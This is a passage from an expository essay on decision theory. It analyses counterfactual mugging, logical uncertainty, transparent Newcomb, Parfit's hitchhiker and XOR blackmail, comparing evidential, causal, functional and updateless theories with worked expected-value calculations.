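Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whether the agent would pay or refuse. After heads, an agent who would pay gets the $10,000 with probability p, and one who would refuse gets it with probability 1 − p, when the predictor is wrong.

- W(pay) = 0.5 × 10,000p − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000p − 50
- W(refuse) = 0.5 × 10,000(1 − p) = 5,000 − 5,000p

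| Accuracy p | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| 0.505 | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| 0.9 | 4,450 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 4,900 | 50 |
| 1 | 4,950 | 0 |

Paying is the better policy when p is above 0.505. This threshold is slightly higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the $100 is a hundredth of the prize, while the $1,000 in the open box was a thousandth.

The coin can also be uneven. Let h be the prior chance of heads, and make the predictor perfect again. The paying policy is then worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), or 10,100h − 100, which is positive when h is above 1/101. Even if the agent had expected tails 99 times in 100, she would do better on average with the paying policy, though only by $1. With both changes at once, paying is better when:

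h × (2p − 1) × 10,000 > (1 − h) × 100

If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, for example, h has to be above 1/21.

An agent who has updated on tails scores paying at −100 and refusing at 0 for every p and h, however large the prize is. The updateless agent pays whenever the paying policy has the higher expected value, however small the difference. With a fair coin, a perfect predictor and a prize of $101, that policy is worth 50 cents, so she hands over $100 after tails. People who are inclined to pay in the original case because $10,000 is so much more than $100 may feel less sure about this version.

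### A card game

The puzzle does not depend on its strange benefactor, since a card game due to Scott Garrabrant has the same structure without one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the game. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability r that the card is high. Alice loses r² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses r² dollars if it is low and (1 − r)² dollars if it is high. They play once. Bob is very good at working out how Alice thinks, but he is in another room and can't see her face.

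Bob does best by being honest. If he believes the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is:

(1 − b)r² + b(1 − r)² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

This is smallest when r = b. Alice wants r to be as low as possible, and she has four policies:

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show only low cards | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
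| Show only high cards | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says 0.5. Under any other policy, he can always tell which card she has.

Suppose Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, she loses nothing. If she hides it, she loses 25 cents when Bob expects her to hide every card, and a dollar when he expects her to show the low ones. Showing looks better whatever Bob expects, so an updating agent shows the card. But an agent who does that can't keep a high card secret, because Bob will know the card is high when she doesn't show it. In the same way, a press officer who denies false rumours and says "no comment" to true ones confirms the true ones.

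Hiding a low card corresponds to paying after tails. It costs Alice 25 cents for certain and would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high, so the policy gains 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 on average. The thresholds differ, although Demski and Garrabrant describe the two problems as equivalent. If the card is high with probability h, hiding every card costs h², while showing the low ones costs h on average. Since h² is smaller than h whenever the card is uncertain, hiding is always the better policy, and there is no counterpart to the 1/101 threshold. Hiding a low card also costs less as high cards become rarer, because Bob's guess falls.

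But hiding everything is better for Alice only if Bob is a fairly good judge of her. Suppose he is always sure whether she hides everything or shows her low cards, but is right only with probability p. If she hides everything, she loses 25 cents when he is right and a dollar when he is wrong, so her average loss is 1 − 0.75p dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses money only on high ones, a dollar when he is right and 25 cents when he is wrong, so her average loss is 0.125 + 0.375p dollars. The two losses are equal at p = 7/9, or about 78%, and Alice should show her low cards if Bob is right less often than that.

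### Which probabilities to use

With a fair coin, everyone uses a prior of 0.5, but the agent in the story starts out being told that the coin landed tails. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that we construct the 50–50 prior ourselves, by working back from the story to a state of belief in which both results were possible. That is easy for a coin, but *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) gives a case where it isn't.

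An urn holds one marble, either red or blue. If it is blue, the predictor asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, the predictor gives her 1,000 units, provided that she would have paid after blue. She has spent much of her life investigating the colour, and her estimate has gone up and down. Unknown to her, other people have been running a prediction market on the same question, and the predictor now shows her a chart of its prices. If q is the probability of red, the paying policy is worth:

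1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 2,000q − 1,000

That is 400 if she uses an earlier estimate of 0.7 for q, −400 if she uses an earlier estimate of 0.3, and −1,000 if she uses what she knows now, so she needs to know which q is right.

One commenter answered that she should use all the information available, as usual. But that includes the colour of the marble, so the same rule would make her refuse in the original coin case too. Another compared the problem to hindsight bias in the law, where a court that knows an accident happened may have to judge how likely it seemed beforehand.

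I think much of the difficulty arises because the story leaves out what the predictor holds fixed when it considers the other colour. Suppose the agent's research is equally likely to end in "probably red" or "probably blue", and the marble is red 70% of the time after "probably red" and 30% after "probably blue". Her policy can depend on the research result as well as on being asked to pay.

If the marble is red, the predictor might ask what she would do if she had the same research result but the marble were blue. Then her behaviour after one research result has no effect on what she gets after the other, so she can consider the two separately. The best policy is to pay after "probably red", where paying is worth 400, and refuse after "probably blue". This is worth 0.5 × 400 = 200 on average. An agent who updates on her research but not on the marble would do the same, so it makes no difference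 whether her prior comes from before or after the research.

Alternatively, the predictor might ask what she would do if the marble had been blue all along, in which case her research would more often have pointed to blue. Suppose her policy leads her to pay in a proportion x of the cases where the marble is blue. She gets the reward in the same proportion of the cases where it is red, so the policy is worth 0.5 × 1,000x − 0.5 × 1,000x = 0. Since this is true of every policy, the research can't help her here, and the relevant probability is the 0.5 she started with.

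She can treat the market prices like her research. She can use the chart if the predictor would have shown her the same one whichever colour the marble was, and holds it fixed in its forecast. Past fluctuations in her estimate matter only if they contain information that her latest estimate leaves out.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts cases like counterfactual mugging with problems in which updateless reasoning leaves the agent better off in her actual situation. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a possible self in a branch she now believes did not happen, so whether the policy has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior.

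### The same coin every week

Demski tests the fixed prior with a predictor that returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 on the strength of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that she would have paid after tails. The prior hasn't changed, so each week's payment is worth 4,950, just like the first. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying, and after a hundred weeks she has handed over $10,000.

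Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by then. Demski considers a requirement he calls "eventual learning", under which the agent may set aside recent observations but must eventually update on each one. If she sets aside only the past year's observations, she pays for a year and then stops. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must meet this requirement. An opponent can reply that meeting it makes the agent inconsistent over time, because by her original prior she loses 4,950 in expected value every time she refuses.

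He takes the requirement seriously mainly because agents have to learn what problem they face. The usual analysis of counterfactual mugging gives the agent a prior that contains only this game. A realistic agent needs a much broader prior, which will include many strange worlds, and in some of them her reward may depend on what she does in this world. Demski's example is a world of lizards who value updating and reward anyone who would refuse the predictor on Earth. If the agent gives the lizards a prior probability of one in a thousand, refusing is the better policy when their reward is above about $4.9 million. An updateless agent keeps the lizards in her calculation even if she has excellent evidence that she is on Earth.

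### A predictor who rewards refusal

The same difficulty appeared in the comments on Nesov's article, where someone introduced No-mega, a contrary counterpart to the original predictor, Omega. No-mega never asks for anything. It works out whether the agent would have paid Omega, and gives her $10,000 if she would have refused.

Let n be the prior probability that she meets No-mega, and 1 − n the probability that she meets Omega. If both predict perfectly:

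- W(pay) = 4,950(1 − n)
- W(refuse) = 10,000n

Paying is better only if n is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. If she thought the two equally likely, refusing would have an expected value of 5,000, compared with 2,475 for paying.

She can't set n to zero just because she sees Omega in front of her. She also sees that the coin landed tails, and the case for paying requires her to set that observation aside. An updateless agent needs a reason to keep one observation and drop the other. An observation is safe to keep only if her policy makes no difference to her payoff in the worlds it rules out. Seeing Omega doesn't meet this condition, because it rules out No-mega's world, where her payoff depends on what she would do if Omega asked.

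A more promising reply is that a third predictor might reward people who would pay Omega. If the agent considers this predictor and No-mega equally likely, their effects cancel out. With a 20% chance of each, Omega has the remaining 60%, and paying is ahead by 0.6 × 4,950 = 2,970. A defender of paying can also argue that No-mega should get a low prior, since describing its behaviour requires describing Omega's game and then adding a rule about it. Both replies are reasonable claims about which prior to have, but the expected utility calculation doesn't supply that prior.

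*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* explains that people normally stipulate the prior in these problems. An agent with a broad prior would pay because she considers muggers more likely than anti-muggers. So "updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging" is a claim about agents whose priors include the game as described and nothing that outweighs it.

An agent may also never have thought of No-mega when she chose her policy. Demski and Garrabrant give this as a general limitation of updateless choice, which only makes sense if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should revise her prior to include it and score her plan again. If No-mega gets a probability of 0.4 in the revised prior, paying is worth 2,970 and refusing 4,000, so she switches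 to refusing. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't call for such a revision, because she was already aware of that possibility. It is hard to decide what probability she would have given to something she had never thought of.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

Yuan (2016) begins *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the answer, but nobody can work it out on the spot, so it seems reasonable to give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts is called logical uncertainty.

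Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the money. If the agent initially thought odd and even were equally likely, the arithmetic is the same as before. Paying is worth 4,950 under the prior and −100 once she knows the digit. But unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could never have been odd.

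This makes it unclear what the predictor is supposed to forecast. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. Suppose the agent is a computer program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. The predictor can't find this out by running the program, because the program will calculate that the digit is odd and pay. Nesov's predictor edits the program, replacing the step that calculates whether the digit is odd with the answer "no". The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent doesn't get the reward.

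A commenter objected that there is no objective fact about what a program would do if the digit were even. The fact may appear in many places in the program, perhaps in different forms, and the result will depend on which of these places the predictor changes. The objection is clearer for simpler facts, such as whether 1 is even, since almost everything a program does might depend on them. Nesov replied that such edits would be harder but not different in kind. The commenter noted that the problem is well defined if the predictor only asks what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even, because it can run her program with that input. But an agent who checks the digit herself may then discover that the predictor lied.

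Nesov also suggests treating the choice of digit as the random event. The agent may not know which digit of pi the predictor was going to pick, and about half of the digits are odd. The other branch is then one in which the predictor picks a different digit, which is possible. This works only if the predictor chose the digit independently of whether it is odd or even. If the predictor looks up an even digit before making the offer, it never pays anyone, and the paying policy is worth −100.

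### Writing a program that will know the answer

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues against the view that the agent should just calculate the digit and refuse to consider impossible branches. In its example, an AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a second program, which will be able to calculate it and will face the offer in the AI's place. The AI gets the resulting utility, and all that matters about the second program is whether it pays. Writing a program that pays is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If both are equally likely, the bet's expected value is $4,950.

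So the AI writes a program that will pay even after it has proved that the digit is even. The proof may be as obvious to that program as 2 + 2 = 4, and giving up money for the sake of a world where arithmetic is different seems absurd. But if the AI prefers a successor that pays, it seems that the AI should also pay once it can calculate the digit. The article doesn't resolve this conflict.

The argument also depends on the predictor rewarding the AI if the digit were odd. In that case the second program would have calculated that the digit is odd, so whether it "would have paid" depends on how the predictor imagines the digit being even. If the predictor runs the program unchanged, a program that pays only when it calculates that the digit is odd would collect the $10,000 if the digit is odd and keep its $100 if it is even. The case for writing a program that pays on an even digit is therefore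 unclear unless the predictor's method is specified.

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) raises the same question for two parties that want to build an AI together. They can agree now on how much weight each party's goals will get, or let the AI set the weights once it knows the relevant mathematics. In one version, a digit of pi determines whether an AI that wants paperclips or one that wants staples controls the universe. If the paperclip AI wins, it can make 10¹⁰ paperclips or let the other make 10²⁰ staples. If the staple AI wins, it can make 10¹⁰ staples or let the other make 10²⁰ paperclips. Before either knows the digit, both do better by agreeing that the winner will give way, because each exchanges a half chance of 10¹⁰ for a half chance of 10²⁰, but the agreement brings the winner nothing once it knows the digit.

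### Why a mathematical prior is hard to specify

A prior over mathematical facts has to satisfy more conditions than a prior over a coin flip, which only has to give 0.5 to each side. By the standard rules of probability, anything that follows from a certainty is also certain. If the agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, and they imply that the 10,000th digit is even, then "even" must have probability 1. To give it 0.5, she has to break the rules for facts she hasn't worked out, while still respecting the connections she has noticed between facts.

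*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) records several attempts to construct such a prior, which would spread probability over theories that may contradict themselves in ways the agent hasn't discovered. One attempt built up theories by adding axioms at random and rejecting any addition that led to a contradiction with a short proof. This construction can get stuck, because adding a claim and adding its denial may both lead to short contradictions.

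Another attempt gave each complete theory a score for how many consistency checks it passed. "If A, then B" counted as true if the best theory containing A and B scored as well as the best theory containing A. This rule counts both "if the axioms of arithmetic hold, they are consistent" and "if the axioms of arithmetic hold, they are inconsistent" as true. The axioms can't prove or disprove their own consistency, so adding either claim to them produces a theory that passes every check.

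The attempt that the workshop judged successful uses proof length. The action an agent is supposed to take may be impossible, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, including every possible result of that action. But proofs that exploit the impossibility are generally long, because they have to simulate the whole agent to show that it won't take the action. The construction therefore draws valid proofs at random, favouring short ones. The probability of utility u given action a is the share of proofs ending in u, among those that start from "the agent does a" and end in some utility. The agent averages these probabilities over several theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd".

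An agent that gives those two theories equal weight pays in the mugging, but it also treats an ordinary bet on the digit as a coin toss. If it can choose which side of an even $100 bet to take, guessing is worth $0 on average and calculating the digit first is worth $100. The workshop's solution was to have the agent choose which program to run next, instead of choosing an action directly. It can then choose a program that calculates the digit for an ordinary bet, and one that pays whatever the digit is for the mugging.

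A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested a similar rule for the predictor, under which it would accept whichever of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" has the shorter proof. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose out because it is easy to prove that the digit is odd. That proof could lead to the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", even though it has nothing to do with how the agent makes decisions.

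Soares and Fallenstein later wrote that updateless decision theory seemed to need a deeper understanding of what would follow if a program gave an output it doesn't actually give. They thought a better grasp of reasoning under logical uncertainty might help, but that there was no satisfactory theory of it yet. Researchers have since developed better methods, including the logical induction in Yuan's title. But even a perfect method for revising mathematical probabilities during a calculation wouldn't settle which stage of the calculation should supply the prior. Suppose the agent's probability that the digit is odd falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.005 as she works. With the usual stakes and a perfect predictor, she should pay if she evaluates her policy using 0.5 or 0.2, and refuse if she uses 0.005.

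## When the choice affects which evidence appears

An agent's policy affects what she sees when a predictor forecasts how she would respond to a piece of evidence and uses the forecast to decide whether to show it to her. This is the other way updating can lead her away from the best policy. It differs from counterfactual mugging, where her policy doesn't affect how likely she is to see tails.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

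*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits Gary Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty. The forecast is right with probability 0.99.

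Suppose the agent looks and sees a full box:

- V(take the large box | full) = 1,000,000
- V(take both | full) = 1,001,000

She can see the money, so her choice is no longer evidence about it, and CDT gives the same two figures. If the large box is empty, taking it alone is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000. Under either theory she takes both boxes whatever she sees.

She has four policies:

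| If full | If empty | Chance of a full box | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the policy in the top row, so she leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees a full box. If she switched to always taking both boxes, she would gain $1,000 in the 1% of cases where she still saw a full box, which is worth $10 on average. But in another 98% of cases she would find an empty box instead of a full one, and lose $999,000 each time. Leaving the $1,000 when the box is full is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.50025.

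The predictor's small error rate also keeps the EDT calculation well defined. If the forecast were certain to be right, nobody would see a full box and take both, so V(take both | full) would be undefined.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same recommendation with FDT. Their agent sees a full box but reasons that if her decision procedure recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. Taking one box is worth 990,000 + 10q and taking both is worth 10,010 + 990q, so taking one is worth far more whatever q is.

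It's debatable whether this makes her more successful. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the two-boxer's usual reply, that people who take both boxes do better than one-boxers who face the same contents. It grants that an engineer designing an agent should consider how the agent's dispositions affect what the boxes contain, but it doesn't accept that someone already facing the boxes should do the same.

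### Why the forecast must be about a response

People often state the rule more loosely, saying that the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent will one-box. This is clear when the box is closed, but it can be impossible to satisfy when the boxes are transparent. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent who takes one box if the large box is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and she takes one. The forecast is wrong either way, so the predictor can't be 99% accurate about her.

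An agent with the opposite policy, who takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty, makes either forecast come true. The loose rule then doesn't determine what she will see, so her policy has no definite value.

One solution, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to Meacham, is to ban policies that falsify the forecast. They prefer to have the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation. Every policy specifies a response to that observation, so the predictor can be right about any agent.

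The best policy depends on which observation the forecast is about. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which is worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 = 990,990. Always taking both is still worth 11,000. An updateless agent who sees a full box therefore takes both, as an EDT agent would. But if the predictor makes a mistake and the updateless agent sees an empty box, she takes only that box and leaves the $1,000, which seems even stranger than leaving $1,000 when the large box contains a million.

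### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will keep it. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent.

Once the agent is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her nothing, so both EDT and CDT recommend refusing. Compared as policies:

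- W(pay) = 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010
- W(refuse) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Each figure is exactly $1,000 below its counterpart for the boxes, $990,010 and $11,000, because subtracting $1,000 from every outcome of the box problem gives the desert problem. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box. The only other difference is that someone left in the desert has no further choice to make, while someone who finds an empty box could still leave the small one behind.

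Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this comes from how the stories are told. Death in the desert is easier to picture than an empty box, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

The agent may also care about keeping her word. If breaking it would lower her utility by more than 1,000 units, paying is the better action even after the rescue, and EDT and CDT both recommend it. *On Functional Decision Theory* favours giving agents preferences like this so that they do well in such situations. For example, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer exposure than give in to a blackmailer. This resolves the conflict between action and policy by changing what the agent wants, so the conflict remains for an agent who cares only about her own survival and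 money.

### The blackmail letter

In all the examples so far in which updating leads to a worse policy, EDT and CDT have made the same mistake, if it is one. A case of blackmail separates them. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites. The rumour has a 1% chance of being true, and termites would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it is true and forecasts what she would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. It then sends the letter if exactly one of these claims holds:

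- The house has termites.
- She would pay.

The letter explains this rule. Philosophers call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two claims is true. If the forecast is always right, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, −1,000,000 | Letter, −1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, −1,000,000 | No letter, 0 |

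Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, she must be in the upper right cell, and if she refuses, she must be in the lower left one:

- V(pay | letter) = −1,000
- V(refuse | letter) = −1,000,000

An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent settles on one probability that the house has termites and uses it for both actions. Paying then costs $1,000 more whatever that probability is, so she refuses. As policies, the two options are worth:

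- W(pay) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990
- W(refuse) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000

An updateless agent also refuses. The three theories now line up differently:

| | EDT | CDT | Updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, large box full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Hitchhiker, after the rescue | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Blackmail letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

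EDT goes wrong here by conditioning on both the letter and the action. Before the letter arrives, her policy is not evidence about termites, whose probability is 0.01 whether she would pay or refuse. But the letter depends on both her policy and the termites, so once she knows it has arrived, each becomes evidence about the other. The probability of termites is then 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses. Conditioning on the letter creates this correlation, and conditioning on the action brings it into the expected utility calculation. A CDT agent conditions on the letter but not on the action, while an updateless EDT agent conditions on her policy but not on the letter.

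CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that agents following them imagine different alternatives. Suppose each agent has refused and is asked what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, which means a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that she would still have termites but would never have received the letter.

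Following EDT can be very expensive. Once the agent has the letter, she will pay any amount below $1,000,000. If the predictor asks for $999,000, a policy of paying loses her $999,010 on average, although the risk itself costs only $10,000 on average. In the original story, from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a company scandal, and the demand is for $100 million. A program that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

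The EDT agent also pays when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.0001 if she pays and 0.5 if she refuses. The expected value of paying is therefore about −1,100, compared with −500,000 for refusing. With these stakes, she would pay whenever the predictor's accuracy was above about 51.3%, but refusing would remain the better policy.

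The termite letter differs from an ordinary threat, such as the computer virus described earlier. A policy of refusing makes an ordinary threat less likely, but it leads to damage if the blackmailer threatens a refuser by mistake. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage. Refusing is the better policy only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who would refuse. With the termite letter, the damage happens equally often under both policies, so there is no such trade-off.

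### Defences of paying

An evidential theorist can defend paying by comparing people who have the same information. Suppose there is a perfect predictor, and 10,000 people would pay while another 10,000 would refuse. In each group, 100 people have termites.

| | People who get the letter | Their average loss | Average loss in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 9,900 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
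| Would refuse | 100 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Someone holding the letter knows she is in the second column. Among people in her position, those who pay lose far less than those who don't. Evidential theorists compared people in the same way to defend one-boxing when the large box was closed.

Soares and Fallenstein give the obvious reply that paying has no effect on whether the bad event has happened. This is a good argument for a causal theorist, but a one-boxer can't use it as it stands, since taking one box also has no effect on whether the money is there. Someone who wants to one-box and refuse to pay needs to explain how the two cases differ.

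The chance of a full box is 99% given a policy of one-boxing and 1% given a policy of two-boxing, but the chance of termites is 1% whether the policy is to pay or to refuse. This is because the predictor uses its forecast to fill the box in Newcomb's problem, and only to choose whom to write to in the termite case. However, the agent can appeal to this difference only if she uses the probabilities from before the letter arrived. If she updates on the letter first, the conditional probabilities of 0 and 1 are correct, and the evidential theorist is right that paying has the higher conditional expected utility.

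An EDT agent would disagree with this verdict before any letter comes. At that point, she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, and she can already calculate that she will want to comply once she receives the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help her. Even if she knows everything about her motives, her choice is still evidence about the termites, because the rule for sending the letter links the two. They also say that requiring a ratifiable decision doesn't help, because she would pay even if she already knew that she was going to.

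Their claim about ratifiability holds if the predictor forecasts what she will actually do, including any slip between deciding and acting, because paying is then ratifiable. If it forecasts only her decision, paying isn't ratifiable, because given the letter and a decision to pay, there are no termites, and she would save $1,000 by refusing. Refusing is ratifiable in this case, because given the letter and a decision to refuse, there are termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to the loss. An EDT agent who accepted Jeffrey's requirement would therefore refuse.

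She would also refuse if she assigned probability zero to paying, because the expected utility conditional on paying would then be undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing James Joyce, argue that this good decision doesn't count in EDT's favour if somebody else has to work out the right action first and convince the agent that she will take it.

### Paying not to know

Free information normally can't lower the value of an agent's prospects, because she can ignore it. Someone who would carry an umbrella without hearing a forecast can still carry one whatever the forecast is.

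An EDT agent facing Newcomb's predictor expects $990,000 if the large box is closed, but only $11,000 if she can see inside. She would pay up to $979,000 not to look, provided the predictor foresees both that she will pay to avoid looking and what she will do next. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her as paying for a blindfold.

She can't look and then ignore what she saw, because she knows she will update. When her reason to leave the $1,000 is strongest, she will no longer regard it as a reason. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless she pays them $1. They don't think this case is very damaging to EDT. By her present standards, her later self would choose badly, and a dollar is a reasonable price for preventing that. She would commit herself to one-boxing instead if that cost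 less.

This result depends on what the predictor foresees. Suppose it forecasts only what she would do with a closed box, and someone unexpectedly offers her a look. She would have one-boxed, so the box is 99% likely to be full. Looking and then taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000. Now she would pay up to $1,000 to look.

Looking is worth nothing to a CDT agent who can no longer influence the forecast, because she takes both boxes anyway. An updateless EDT agent would pay up to $10 to look if the predictor's rule concerns her response to a full box. She expects $990,000 with the box closed and $990,010 with it open, because she can also take the small box in the rare cases when the large one is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT has the advantage that its followers never expect to lose by learning something. This claim needs a qualification, because a predictor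 could leave the box empty for anyone who looks, and every agent would then lose by looking, however she used what she saw.

### Managing the news

Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". The ostrich is someone who manages the news, meaning that she chooses an action because it would be a good sign, although it does nothing to bring about what it is a sign of. Isaacs and Levinstein think the charge is correct, but they don't think it is established by Newcomb's problem, the example Lewis relied on. FDT also recommends one-boxing, because it treats the forecast as depending on the output of the agent's decision procedure. A one-boxer therefore needn't be managing the news, even if an EDT agent who one-boxes is.

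A better example would show EDT giving clearly bad advice that other theories reject. One attempt, by Frank Arntzenius, involves a predictor who tells an agent whether she will win her next bet. Suppose a team wins 90% of its games. A bet on the team wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet against it wins $2 or loses $1. If the predictor tells her that she will win, betting against the team wins her $2 instead of $1, and if it tells her that she will lose, betting against the team loses her $1 instead of $2. Under EDT she therefore always bets against the team and loses an average of 70 cents per game, while always betting on it would gain her an average of 70 cents.

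Her policy here changes how often she hears good news. But the story has the same defect as the loose rule for transparent boxes. Suppose an agent bets against the team when told she will win and on it when told she will lose. If the team is going to win, either announcement would be false, so no accurate predictor could make one. Isaacs and Levinstein have other complaints. They find it odd that anyone could predict whether bets will win, and that the argument concerns only what tends to happen in the long run.

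They count the termite letter as evidence for Lewis's charge too, but prefer a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell with a light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John now sees red and doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

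Paying does nothing about the torture. But if John is someone who pays, he may have rigged this light himself in the first round, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Imagine 2,000 prisoners in his situation, with 1,000 tosses landing each way:

| | Red lights seen after tails | Red lights seen after heads | Share seen after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Always pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

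The payments add 90 red lights to each column. A thousand people suffer torture under either policy, but a red light is slightly weaker evidence of torture under the second. Under EDT, John compares a 0.9 chance of torture with a 0.867 chance. Paying costs him at most $2 over the two rounds, so he pays if he would give up more than about $61 to avoid certain torture.

These probabilities assume that John should treat each red light as equally likely to be the one he is looking at. Some philosophers hold that he learns only that he sees red at least once. Then the chance of torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so he keeps his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and they argue that every major view about such cases gives the figures 0.9 and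 0.867.

CDT and FDT both recommend that John keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the argument from wealth, which evidential theorists use in Newcomb's problem, favours not paying here, because people who pay are tortured just as often and end up poorer. The tickle defence does not help evidential theorists either, because the evidence comes from John's knowledge that he acts the same way in both rounds, and no prior feeling screens it off.

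Their comparison with a migraine service makes the mistake easier to see. A company warns its customers the day before each migraine, and for an extra fee it will also send false alarms at random, so that each warning is less worrying. Nobody should buy the false alarms, and an EDT agent wouldn't, since they don't change her overall risk of migraine. But if she has just received a warning, it would be good news to learn that she had bought them. John, similarly, pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

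*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) gives a related argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A woman in a white room is offered a bet on a coin that has already been tossed. She assigns probability 2/3 to the outcome in which she is offered the same bet in a black room on another day. In that case, accepting is evidence that she accepts both times, for a total gain of 18. In the other case, accepting loses 24. Under EDT the bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. A causal theorist counts only the 9 she gains in this room, which gives 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she declines. If the coin is fair, always accepting is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. The EDT agent counts the extra day twice, once in the probability of 2/3 and again when she adds up her winnings.

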